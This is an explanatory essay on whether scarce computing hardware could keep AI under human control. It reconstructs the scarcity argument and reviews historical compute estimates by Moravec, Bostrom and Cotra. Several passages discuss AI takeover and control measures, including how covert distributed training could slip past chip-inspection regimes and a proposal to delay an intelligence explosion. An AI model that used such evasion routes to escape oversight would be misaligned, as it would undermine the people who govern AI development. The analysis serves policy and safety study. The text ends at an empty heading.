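# Hardware scarcity as a reason to think AI can be controlled: the past record and today's compute thresholds

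## The argument from scarcity and its four premises

The argument from scarcity is that artificial intelligence (AI) will stay under human control because the hardware that dangerous AI would need is scarce. Versions of it are nearly as old as the electronic computer. In the early 1950s, people took reassurance from how simple and bulky computers were compared with a human brain. In 2026, the reassurance comes from the price of data centers and the small number of companies that can fill them with chips. Lawmakers have also made use of this scarcity, and some rules now place extra duties on the makers of any model whose training took more than a stated amount of calculation. To evaluate the argument, or whether the rules depend on it, we first need a way to measure calculation.

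### Compute and how to count it

Compute means the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system, and by extension the hardware that supplies it. This amount is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of numbers in the format computers use for decimals. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) uses the example of Nvidia's A100, an AI chip rated at 312 trillion FLOP per second. At that speed, it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. The largest known training run as of mid-2026 was for xAI's model Grok 4, which took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI. Fifty thousand A100s running at full rated speed would need about a year to perform that many operations.

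A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them until the model predicts text well. Inference is the use of the finished model, for example to answer a question. A developer needs the training compute only once per model, but needs inference compute for every use. Training compute is approximately C ≈ 6ND, where C is the total in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training text. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

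Inference capacity is harder to estimate from hardware. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents, models that carry out multi-step tasks, grew 4.6-fold in a year in which raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Adding up chip speeds alone would have understated the growth in agent capacity.

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to past training runs, that links the size of a run to the quality of the model. The usual measure of quality is the loss, a number that falls as the model gets better at predicting text it has not seen. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, start from a widely used version:

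L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss and E is the part of it that no amount of training removes. The other two terms are the errors that come from having too few parameters and too little text. A, B, α and β are constants. If α were 0.3, multiplying the parameters by ten would halve the middle term, and halving it again would take another factor of ten. Each further improvement multiplies the compute needed, which is why people in the field count compute in powers of ten and why a shortage of it can seem to block further progress.

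Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods or data that reduces the compute needed to reach a given capability. Ho and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which Hernandez and Brown re-implemented a series of popular image classifiers and found that matching AlexNet, the best system of 2012, by then took 44 times less compute.

Effective compute is training compute adjusted for algorithmic progress, so that better methods count as more compute. A run with twice the FLOP of an older one, using methods three times as efficient, has six times the effective compute. Ho and colleagues build this into the scaling law by letting "effective" parameters and "effective" data grow exponentially with the calendar year, even when the actual parameter count N and dataset size D stay fixed. Heim and Koessler stress that effective compute is always relative to some test of performance. Researchers have not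 agreed on which test to use.

Pretraining loss is an incomplete guide to a model's capabilities. Developers first pretrain a language model on a large amount of text, then apply reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers and teaches it skills such as solving science problems and writing code. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that pretraining loss does not depend on this later stage. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning.

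In 2024 Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pretraining compute, partly because fine-tuning usually added about 1 percent to the total, and at most about 14 percent for any large model they knew of. But they also cited estimates that improvements made after pretraining could raise capability as much as five to twenty times more training compute would, so large gains in capability can add little to the compute count.

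### The argument, premise by premise

People who take comfort from scarce hardware seldom write the reasoning out in full. Reconstructed, it has four premises:

1. An AI system that could escape human control needs at least R units of compute.
2. The relevant actors cannot obtain R before some date T.
3. R does not fall much before T.
4. Below R, systems stay controllable, and people use the time until T to prepare.

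If the first three premises hold, no system that could escape control exists before T. This is only a forecast, and it is reassuring only to someone who also accepts premise 4. Distinguishing the forecast from the reassurance matters for reading the historical record fairly, because some authors only estimated R or T, and it was their readers who concluded that there was nothing to worry about yet.

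Premise 1 doesn't specify whether R measures the compute needed to train a dangerous model or to run one. Training could take an enormous amount of compute even if running a copy takes very little. Someone who steals or downloads the trained model needs only enough compute to run it. R therefore has at least two values, one for the first developer and a much lower one for anyone who later obtains a copy.

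"Relevant actors" in premise 2 is similarly open to interpretation. It might mean the richest company in the world, any government, or a small group working in secret, and T comes much later for the small group than for the company. How much later is an empirical question, and for a fixed level of performance the gap can be short. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that performance first seen in the most capable models becomes available on consumer hardware within a year. Cheaper chips and better methods both contribute to this spread. As Heim and Koessler explain, cheaper chips change who can afford a run of a given size but not what the run produces, so falling chip prices count against premise 2. Better methods do change what the run produces, so algorithmic progress counts against premise 3.

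In its strict form, premise 3 is the fixed-requirement assumption that R, the compute needed for a dangerous capability, stays fixed or falls too slowly to matter. It is the easiest of the four premises to leave unstated, since anyone who quotes a single figure for R has already assumed it. A 2026 post, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, cites three estimates that put the fall for language models at roughly three- to fourfold a year. The fall may also be uneven. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72 percent of the measured gains (on a logarithmic scale, at 2023 levels of compute) to the switch from the LSTM, an older kind of network, to the transformer that today's language models use. If most of the fall generally comes in rare jumps like this, several years of little change are weak evidence that R is stable.

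Premise 4 combines two claims that can fail separately. One is that systems below R are safe to have around. This assumes a sharp boundary at R between manageable and unmanageable systems, which the evidence on scaling gives little reason to expect. Loss improves smoothly with compute, but Heim and Koessler point out that particular abilities can appear to jump, and that risk also depends on who uses a model and how well society can absorb an attack or a failure. A system below R might also help to lower R. Lorica reports that OpenAI's chief scientist thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training methods could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries. In that case, a system that looked harmless would be weakening premise 3 during the supposedly safe period.

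The other claim, that people use the waiting time to prepare, is about politics and research effort, so facts about chips cannot establish it. If nobody works on the problem, a thirty-year delay leaves the world about as unprepared as a one-year delay would, but with more hardware.

### How long the wait lasts

Premises 2 and 3 together imply a waiting time, and the arithmetic for it is short. Let C be the compute of today's largest training run and let it grow by a factor g each year. After t years it stands at C × g^t. Setting that equal to R and solving for t gives

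t = ln(R/C) / ln(g)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Now drop the fixed-requirement assumption and let R shrink by a factor a each year. The two curves meet when C × g^t equals R / a^t, and the only change in the formula is that g × a takes the place of g. A falling requirement shortens the wait exactly as faster hardware growth would, which is the reasoning behind effective compute.

Suppose R is a million times C, so that ln(R/C) is about 13.8. The result then depends on the growth rate assumed. If a fixed budget is spent on steadily cheaper chips, the annual growth factor might be 1.3, near the bottom of the range implied by the figures Heim and Koessler cite, in which the FLOP a dollar buys double every 2.1 to 2.5 years. If budgets rise too, as they have for actual training runs, the factor might be four, the annual growth Heim and Koessler report since 2010. Adding threefold annual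 algorithmic progress raises the factor to twelve. The threefold rate is close to the estimate of Ho and colleagues, who found that the compute requirement halved about every eight months. The table compares these illustrative rates with more recent ones from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated in November 2026, keeping the threefold rate for algorithmic progress the same.

| What grows | Illustrative factor per year | Wait in years | Recent factor per year | Wait in years |
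|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute per dollar, fixed budget | 1.3 | 53 | 1.49 | 35 |
| Compute of the largest training runs | 4 | 10 | 5 | 8.6 |
| The same, plus better methods | 12 | 5.6 | 15 | 5.1 |

R is the same throughout this table. The difference between 53 years and 5.6 comes entirely from whether one counts rising budgets and improving methods, and mostly from the budgets. Someone who considered only chip prices could have predicted them correctly and still missed the date by more than four decades.

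Because the wait depends on the logarithm of R, a careful estimate of R provides a good deal of reassurance when growth is slow but very little when it is fast. If the estimate is too low by a factor of a thousand, correcting it adds 26 years in which to prepare at 1.3-fold annual growth, but less than three years at twelvefold growth.

The rates are illustrative, and there are good reasons, including cost, to distrust them over long periods. Suppose today's largest run uses 10^26 FLOP, which Heim and Koessler priced in 2024 at about $70 million of rented chips. If that compute grew a millionfold in ten years while compute per dollar improved 1.3-fold a year, a single run would cost around $5 trillion. It is hard to imagine anyone paying that, which counts in favor of scarcity.

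The third row of the table mostly avoids it, though, because the developer needs only about 2,200 times today's FLOP. Better methods provide the remaining factor of 450, and the final run costs roughly $36 billion. For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spends close to $40 billion a year on all its compute and infrastructure, based on the third quarter of 2026.

Chip supply is another constraint. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of newly sold AI chips grows 2.5-fold a year, half the growth rate of the largest training runs, so those runs must either take a growing share of the world's chips or slow down. If their growth slowed to 2.5-fold a year, the wait would lengthen to 15 years if methods stayed the same, or to just under 7 years if methods improved threefold a year.

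Growth can also speed up. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to data OpenAI published on 13 of its models. They found that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. A formula with one constant growth rate cannot represent that change.

### Four uses of scarcity

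People appeal to scarce compute for different purposes, and an objection that is fatal to one purpose may leave another standing.

The oldest use of the argument is to claim that dangerous AI cannot be built yet, so there is time. This claim of delay needs all four premises at full strength: a value for R, a date for T, a requirement that stays fixed until then, and people who use the time. A person who says "not for fifty years" has usually defended the second premise and assumed the others.

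Scarcity of pace is the claim that AI progress will stay slow enough for institutions to react, even if AI is already powerful, because each further step takes much more compute than the last and factories can make only so many chips a year. The claim does not depend on a particular R or date T. It requires premise 1 to hold at every step, so that improvement keeps taking more compute. Premises 2 and 3 must hold as statements about rates, meaning that the supply of compute grows slowly and better methods cannot substitute for it. Premise 4 matters as much as it does for delay, since slow progress helps only if somebody reacts.

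Some current proposals would deliberately slow AI progress. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that AI companies disclose how they divide their compute, verified by an independent auditor, and then shift compute from research that makes models more capable to serving customers and safety research. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a runaway process in which AI improves AI, by a year. They write that the delay alone would most likely not prevent an AI takeover, and that governments should use it to put a more durable regime in place. They thus treat the second half of premise 4 as a task that somebody still has to carry out.

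A government may reason that whoever controls the chips controls AI. It then treats premise 2 as a policy goal instead of a forecast, and tries to make it true by denying chips to some actors or monitoring how they use them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call chips "the fundamental substrate" of AI development and sketch how inspectors might locate them and check that no data center is running a training job above an agreed size. In one version, each data center records its chips' work and shows that the unaccounted chip-hours are too few to hide a violation.

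The lever needs premise 1, because it can't control a developer who can do without much compute. It also depends heavily on premise 3. Scher and Thiergart worry about sites of perhaps 5,000 chips that could join with others in a large covert run. One such site, filled with A100s running at full rated speed, would need about two years to perform 10^26 FLOP. If R is 10^26 today and falls threefold a year, then two years from now the same site could perform R in about twelve weeks without buying any more chips. An inspection regime designed around today's R would have to keep lowering the minimum size of site it covers, and Scher and Thiergart count algorithmic progress and distributed training (spreading one run over many sites) among the core difficulties. From premise 4, the lever requires that whatever escapes inspection be harmless and that whoever controls the lever be responsible.

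Compute can also serve just as a marker that shows regulators which models to examine. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Heim and Koessler defend such thresholds as an "initial filter". They acknowledge that training compute correlates only imperfectly with loss, as does loss with capabilities and capabilities with risk. But compute is cheap to measure, developers can estimate it before training starts, and outsiders can verify it without seeing a company's secrets. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls compute "a very imperfect proxy" for risk and concludes that a compute threshold should not determine whether a risky activity may go ahead.

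The argument from scarcity needs far less support when compute only marks which models to examine. Premise 1 has to hold only as a tendency, with most of the worrying models above the threshold. Premise 2 hardly matters, because the threshold still works when many developers cross it, although the regulator's workload grows. If R falls, the regulator can lower the threshold, provided it does so in time. Only a weak version of the first half of premise 4 is needed, that models below the threshold are unlikely enough to cause large-scale harm that skipping the examination is reasonable. A dangerous model below the threshold goes unexamined, at least under this rule, which is a more serious error than evaluating a harmless model unnecessarily. The claim can also become stronger without anyone deciding that it should. An official who begins to treat "below the threshold" as "safe" has adopted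 the strong form of premises 1 and 4, and also the fixed-requirement assumption if the threshold never moves.

### Reassurances that do not rest on hardware

Only some of the people who have told the public to relax about AI based their reassurance on a shortage of computers. A reassurance depends on scarcity when it would fail if compute were free and unlimited.

Arthur Samuel, a computer scientist known for an early program that learned to play checkers, made an argument that does not depend on scarce hardware. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), had attacked the common view that nothing can come out of a machine that people did not put in (*Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, 1960). Samuel defended that view in *Science* a few months later. He wrote that a machine "does not possess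 a will" and that any intentions it appears to have are its programmer's or follow from them by the programmer's rules (quoted in Today in Science History, *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*). This may be wrong, but a faster computer would not refute it.

A few years earlier, Wiener had relied on the limits of hardware. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) looked back at a 1952 paper in which Wiener saw no great harm in computers. Samuel attributed this partly to Wiener's belief that the computer's "spatial inferiority" to the brain would always limit it severely. That is an argument from scarcity with T set at never. By the time Samuel wrote, engineers were promising a million circuit elements on a chip one centimeter square. The 1952 paper also denied that machines posed the dangers of an independent will. Progress in chips undid the reassurance about hardware but did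 not affect this second one. Samuel still thought in 1981 that Wiener's later fears were largely unjustified.

Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, made a different case in 2011 against the prediction, associated with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, that superhuman AI would bring about a "singularity" by 2045. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, he argued that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that getting the software requires understanding the brain in scientific detail, duplicating brains, or creating something equivalent from scratch. He thought a detailed understanding by 2045 would take a massive acceleration of science, because researchers had only begun to understand the brain. His conclusion does not depend on Kurzweil's hardware projections being wrong.

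The longer Allen's software obstacle lasts, the less protection scarce hardware would offer once that obstacle is overcome. While people wait for the software, computers keep getting cheaper. If the compute a dollar buys grows 1.3-fold a year, a fixed budget in 2045 would buy about 7,500 times as much compute as in 2011. If the missing idea then arrived, the hardware would already be in place. This is usually called a compute overhang, a stock of hardware larger than current methods use, which better methods could suddenly exploit.

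## Estimates of how much hardware human-level AI would need

Premise 1 requires a value for R. For seventy years, researchers have usually estimated it by studying the human brain, the only known system with human-level intelligence, and asking when a machine would match it. Some estimated the brain's storage. Others estimated its speed in operations per second, which gives the R for running a human-level system. Since 2020, the best-known estimates have been of the total FLOP needed for training, which gives the R for making one.

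### Turing's storage estimate

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed an imitation game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He predicted that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about 10^9 bits would play it so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying the machine after five minutes.

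Turing's figure of a billion binary digits is 125 megabytes. Hardware reached that size earlier than he predicted, and the supercomputers of 1990 already had about eight times as much memory, but no program available in 2000 could hold a convincing conversation on whatever topic the interrogator chose. The language models that can do so today are much larger. A model with 100 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 1,600 times Turing's figure. Nobody has established how small such a program could be, but 10^9 bits looks low.

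### Moravec's comparison of eye and computer

Hans Moravec, who worked on robot vision at Stanford in the 1970s, thought AI was disappointing people because its computers were far too weak. *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (Moravec, 1976) compares the nervous system in two ways with the PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories at the time.

One comparison used vision. The optic nerve has about a million fibers, and the eye handles about ten images a second. Moravec assumed the visual cortex was deep enough for about a thousand successive operations on each image, so the visual system would perform about 10,000 simple operations a second, each on a whole million-point image. A PDP-10 needed 160 seconds for one such operation, which made it 1.6 million times too slow to match the visual system. The other comparison used the rate at which neurons can switch. If 40 billion neurons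 can each fire or stay silent every millisecond, the brain can generate 4 × 10^13 bits a second, about a million times the computer's maximum.

Moravec expected falling prices to close the gap in a decade. He estimated that a million dollars would buy a thousand small computers in 1976 and the equivalent of a million of them in 1986, if costs fell a hundredfold over the first five years and tenfold over the next five. But by his own later figures, a million dollars spent on low-end personal computers in 1990 still bought only about a thousandth of that computing power.

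John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser and one of the founders of AI research, rejected both Moravec's premise and his date. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he wrote that existing computers, "well enough programmed", could reach human-level intelligence. He doubted that the ideas of the time would be enough even with a billion times more processing power, though he allowed that the shortest path might include Moravec's millionfold increase. In his view, R was already within reach, but the necessary theory was missing.

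The method for which Moravec is best known, scaling up from the retina to the whole brain, came later. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, dates it to the mid-1980s. The full version is in a paper from the end of the following decade, Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*. The retina sends about a million edge and motion detections to the brain ten times a second, and a robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection:

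10^6 detections × 10 per second × 100 instructions = 10^9 instructions per second

Moravec scaled up from the retina to the whole brain, which is about 100,000 times as large, and got a total of 10^14 instructions per second. He assumed very efficient programs that would reproduce the overall function of groups of a thousand neurons without simulating each neuron.

Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue played chess with about one-thirtieth of that power, and Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply about the same fraction of his brainpower to chess. The check is weak because nobody had measured that fraction independently, and one-third might have seemed plausible too if Deep Blue had been ten times faster.

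Moravec's estimate also grew over time. By his 2004 account, it began at about 10^12 operations per second in 1974 and rose to 10^13 in the mid-1980s, when he scaled up from the retina to the whole brain by number of neurons. Scaling from the same retina by volume instead raised the estimate tenfold, to 10^14.

Moravec's 1998 forecast of when the hardware would arrive was much more accurate than his 1976 one. In 1998 he expected 10^14 instructions per second in cheap machines in the 2020s and in home computers before 2030. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card that went on sale in 2022 for $1,599 (about $900 in 1998 money), performs more than 10^14 operations a second in the low-precision arithmetic that AI programs use. This is clearly accurate for a forecast made a quarter of a century ahead, even though a graphics card is not a complete computer and its operations are not quite Moravec's instructions.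 Albanie (2025), who now evaluates AI models, looks back on both papers in *Reflections on 2025* and writes that betting against Moravec "has historically been a great way to miss the big trends".

Moravec was less accurate about who would use the hardware first. He noted in 1998 that the largest supercomputers were already within a factor of a hundred of the brain, but thought nobody would use a twenty-million-dollar machine to imitate one person when people were plentiful. He expected AI to wait until a human-equivalent "brain" cost about $1,000. Instead, companies built enormous clusters for AI well before home computers were that powerful. They could justify the expense because a trained model can serve millions of customers. Moravec himself had pointed out that training could happen once on big computers "at the factory", and that the results could then go into any number of cheaper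 machines.

His history of the field is also some of the best evidence for premise 1. Between 1960 and 1990 general computing power grew a hundred-thousandfold, but the power available to a typical AI program stayed at about a million instructions per second, because budgets per researcher fell as fast as prices did. Programs that read text and recognized speech spread in the 1990s, when researchers got faster machines, as one would expect if hardware had been holding AI back. But McCarthy's point about missing ideas also fits much of this history, because learning methods changed over the same years.

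### Bostrom's range

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used Moravec's figure of 10^14 operations per second as a lower bound and calculated an upper bound of about 10^17. He multiplied 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal, then rounded the result. The upper bound is the computing power needed to simulate every neuron individually. The lower bound applies if programmers can replace groups of neurons with something that needs less computation.

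The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10^12 operations a second. Bostrom assumed that speed would double every 12 to 18 months, so supercomputers would reach the lower bound between 2004 and 2008 and the upper bound between 2015 and 2024. Both forecasts came true. IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14 by October 2005, as Bostrom recorded in a postscript, and the American supercomputer Summit passed 10^17 in 2018.

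Bostrom distinguished these dates from the arrival of AI. He thought researchers might need another decade to get access to such machines. The software would depend on finding out how the brain learns, and his "wild guess" was that this would take fifteen years. In a 2008 addition, he estimated the chance of superintelligence (an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field) by 2033 at less than 50 percent.

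Bostrom thought that backpropagation, a method for adjusting a network's parameters by tracing its errors backward through the layers, worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but scaled badly. Developers now use it to train models with hundreds of billions of parameters. Training them has taken far more compute than anyone would infer from the speed of a brain.

### The biological anchors report

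In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaking organization Open Philanthropy, published the *Draft report on AI timelines*, usually called the biological anchors report. It estimated when somebody could afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, the draft was more than 200 pages long and had already informed work on AI governance, although probably few people had read all of it. Holden Karnofsky summarized the report for lay readers in Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI*. He called it the forecast he found most informative, but considered its complexity and many uncertain assumptions weaknesses.

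The model begins with R, the training compute that transformative AI would take with the methods of 2020. Cotra drew candidates for R from biology:

- The lifetime anchor is the computation a brain performs while a person grows up. At 10^15 FLOP per second for about thirty years, or 10^9 seconds, this is 10^24 FLOP, before any allowance for machines learning less efficiently than children.
- The neural network anchors assume a model that costs about as much to run as a brain, and use trends from machine learning to estimate how much experience it would need.
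- The genome anchor sets the number of parameters by the amount of information in human DNA, on the theory that evolution stored there what a brain needs in order to learn.
- The evolution anchor adds up the computation in all animal nervous systems over evolutionary history, most of it in nematode worms. The figure usually quoted is 10^41 FLOP, though Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from February 2026, gives 10^45.

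The neural network anchors received most of the weight. For them, the training cost is roughly

C = F × H × n

where F is the compute needed to run the model for one second, n is the number of lessons it needs and H is the length of each lesson in seconds. H, called the horizon, is the time that passes before the model can find out whether it did well. A model that learns from predicting the next word gets its answer almost at once. If it could learn to run a company only from the results of year-long projects, H would be about 30 million seconds and the training cost would rise by the same factor. Cotra therefore calculated separate versions for short, medium and long horizons.

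Cotra took a weighted average of the anchors to get a probability distribution over R. She then projected how much training compute developers could buy. She assumed that the price of compute would halve about every two and a half years, and that spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to a ceiling of 1 percent of American GDP. She also assumed that better algorithms would reduce R by a factor of about 1.3 a year. The probability of transformative AI by a given year is the share of the distribution that lies below the amount of compute a developer could afford that year.

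Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* reported in 2022 that the curve gave a 10 percent chance by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100. That August, Cotra moved her own median earlier, to about 2040.

Cotra's model assumes that the requirement, R, falls every year instead of staying fixed. The date it forecasts still depends on how fast R falls, and Cotra warned readers that she had spent less time on that input than on any other main component.

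### Does biology fix the requirement?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic, attacked the whole method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), subtitled *The Trick That Never Works*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a common name for human-level AI.) The essay opens with him talking to an imaginary Moravec of 1988, who projects strong AI for about 2010. Yudkowsky objects that a brain and an AI system use computation differently, so the amount one uses does not determine how much the other needs. He argues that the requirement depends on what designers know, and that they can't tell how much computation an unknown method will need until they have nearly found it.

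The anchors give this objection some support. The lifetime and evolution figures both come from biology, yet they differ by at least seventeen orders of magnitude. Choosing between them means judging whether AI development will be more like learning over a lifetime or more like evolution, which can't be determined from facts about neurons.

Defenders of the report replied that it was meant to bound the date more than to pinpoint it. If brute force with known methods would succeed by some year, then finding a method that needed less computation would only bring the date forward. They also pointed out that Cotra had used biology alongside evidence from machine learning, including the computation needed to train a model by gradient descent (the gradual adjustment of parameters to reduce error), which is much less than repeating evolution would take.

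The reply defends the report as a source of upper bounds but gives less support to the median of 2052, which many readers treated as a best guess. The bound holds only if known methods would work with the estimated amount of compute. Yudkowsky raises the possibility in his essay that our ignorance could mean AI needs more compute than biology suggests, in which case the estimate would not be an upper bound.

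Yudkowsky expected AI sooner than Cotra did because he thought that if existing methods would not work until the 2050s, researchers would probably discover something better first. He had earlier accepted an even-odds bet on 2030 with the economist Bryan Caplan, though not entirely seriously. Astral Codex Ten considers each side partly right. No new paradigm had replaced deep learning by February 2026, and progress had stayed smooth enough to measure in effective compute, as Cotra had assumed. But Yudkowsky now looks right that 2050 was too late, because the existing methods worked sooner than Cotra expected.

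That verdict came before OpenAI released data showing how sharply its pretraining loss had dropped since early 2026. If the faster pace comes from new methods, some of what Yudkowsky predicted may be happening within the deep learning paradigm.

### Which inputs were wrong

The best evidence on the report's errors comes from a later model built on it. In 2023 Tom Davidson extended Cotra's approach to include AI systems that speed up AI research, and projected full automation of the economy around 2040. John Crox reran Davidson's model with newer data in *Takeoff speeds update* (2025). In the original model, effective compute grew about 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI's measurements implied about twelvefold growth, combining a four- to fivefold increase in physical compute with a threefold gain from better algorithms.

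The waiting-time formula from the previous section shows how much the growth rate matters. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train, and Astral Codex Ten puts AGI about twelve orders of magnitude beyond that. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year, closing the gap takes 30 years, until 2050, which is close to Cotra's median. At twelvefold growth, it takes 11 years, until 2031.

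The largest single error was in Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress. She based it mainly on Hernandez and Brown's study of image classifiers, in which the compute needed to match AlexNet halved about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for a transformative model, reasoning that researchers can optimize directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a model that nobody has built. Halving every 16 months is a 1.7-fold improvement per year. Cotra assumed 1.3-fold, and the measured rate for frontier models has been about 3-fold. On a logarithmic scale, her adjustment accounts for about a third of the shortfall, and the rest comes from Hernandez and Brown's rate. Astral Codex Ten attributes that remainder to the choice of task, because later research found much faster progress on hard tasks than on easy ones such as matching AlexNet.

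The share of the total error due to algorithms depends on the baseline. By Crox's figures, the share is about half, and faster growth in physical compute accounts for the rest. According to Astral Codex Ten, the forecasters expected 3.6-fold growth and the actual growth was 10.7-fold, which raises the share due to algorithms to about three-quarters. By that account, Cotra forecast spending and chip prices quite well, and her main omission on hardware was that training runs would also get longer.

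Some critics had identified the weak point in advance. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the report's elaborate structure mostly restated an assumption that Moore's law, the steady improvement of chips, would continue. He also mentioned in passing that the algorithmic forecast rested on one paper about classifiers, which proved to be the more important criticism. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI evaluation organization Apollo Research, later objected that Cotra had used single fixed values for the rates of progress instead of ranges. This made the model overconfident, and it gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely.

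Crox's rerun changed both the growth rates and the compute requirement. Updating the growth rates alone moved the projected date of full automation from 2040 to late 2034. For the requirement, Crox assumed that the models of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5 percent of AI research tasks, and extrapolated to 2 × 10^32 effective FLOP, where Davidson had used 10^36. Both changes together gave late 2028 in the central scenario, and about 2030 on average across several scenarios. The 2.5 percent is a judgment that Crox admits is hard to ground in data. If it is roughly right, though, the original requirement was several thousand times too high, and the anchors held up less well than Astral Codex Ten suggests.

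### Scoring the estimates

10^14 operations per second still looks like a reasonable estimate of the computing speed needed to run a human-level system. A language model needs about 2 FLOP per parameter to produce each token. Llama 3.1 405B, an open model with 405 billion parameters that Meta released in 2024, uses about 8 × 10^13 FLOP per second when it writes 100 tokens a second. It does a wide range of intellectual work at close to the computing speed Moravec proposed, though it is not a human-level system and newer models often use many more tokens on a problem.

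The same figure is far too low as a guide to making such a system. A machine performing 10^14 operations a second would need about 160,000 years to complete the 5 × 10^26 FLOP of Grok 4's training. Moravec expected the training computers to be perhaps a thousand times more powerful than those in the robots, but even a computer that powerful would need about 160 years. Judged by brain speed alone, the hardware was sufficient in 2005, but it was still many orders of magnitude short of what training would take.

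Cotra's report estimates training compute directly, which avoids that mistake. Grok 4 used 500 times the raw lifetime figure without producing what people generally agree is transformative AI, so the lifetime anchor was too low unless it includes a large allowance for inefficient learning. The evolution anchor is so large that no training run will test it soon. The medium-horizon neural network anchor remains plausible.

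| Estimate | Hardware date | Requirement | Conclusion about control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950: 10^9 bits by about 2000 | Right, and about a decade early | Probably too low | None attached to the forecast |
| Moravec, 1976: a million PDP-10s' worth for $1 million by 1986 | Wrong by a factor of more than a thousand | Too low by his own later estimates | Machines will outclass humans |
| Moravec, 1998: 10^14 per second in cheap machines in the 2020s | Right | Plausible for running, far too low for training | Human advantages will last about fifty years at most |
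| Bostrom, 1998: 10^14 per second by 2004–2008, 10^17 by 2015–2024 | Right at both ends | Plausible for running, too low for training | People will probably build superintelligence even without a guarantee of safety |
| Cotra, 2020: a range of training totals, with a median date of 2052 | Effective compute grew much faster than forecast | Unsettled, possibly too high | A reason to prepare |

The last column contains no claim that scarce hardware would keep AI under control for decades. Moravec concluded something close to the opposite in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), where he predicted that however benevolent the machines were, "homo sapiens will simply be outclassed", and welcomed them as humanity's successors. In his 1998 paper, he compared growing computing power to a flood rising over a landscape of human abilities. After the paper's most reassuring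 line, "We feel safe on our peaks", he warned that the peaks would be under water within another half century. In *Rise of the Robots*, he expected robots to start rivaling human intelligence by 2050, some two decades after cheap hardware would permit it.

In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) expected the next decade's robots to have reptile-like skills and to act for people as "literal-minded slaves". This prediction about weaker machines is the closest he came to offering reassurance. Like premise 4, it ties obedience to limited computing power, but only for about ten years.

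Bostrom was not reassured by the wait for hardware either. He called it contentious whether programmers could guarantee that a superintelligence would be obedient or even harmless, and thought people would probably build one even without that guarantee. In the 1970s, only a minority of AI researchers thought hardware was scarce. Moravec recalls that the orthodox position was McCarthy's, that existing computers were powerful enough.

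This literature therefore contains fewer explicit promises of decades of safety than one might expect from current retellings. Wiener's 1952 remark that the computer was inferior to the brain is closer to such a promise than anything these forecasters wrote. Astral Codex Ten accuses critics of the biological anchors report of using its uncertainty as an excuse to keep believing that everything was fine, but does not quote any who did.

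A late forecast date could still encourage people to wait, even if the forecaster never suggested it. AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), an interview with Cotra, presents the timing of powerful AI as worth knowing for anyone who wants to shape its development. Karnofsky wrote that the sooner such AI might come, the more important it was to think now about making the change go well. He meant this as a call to prepare, but by the same reasoning, preparation looks less urgent to a reader who expects such AI in 2052.

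## Predictions that the growth of computing power would run out

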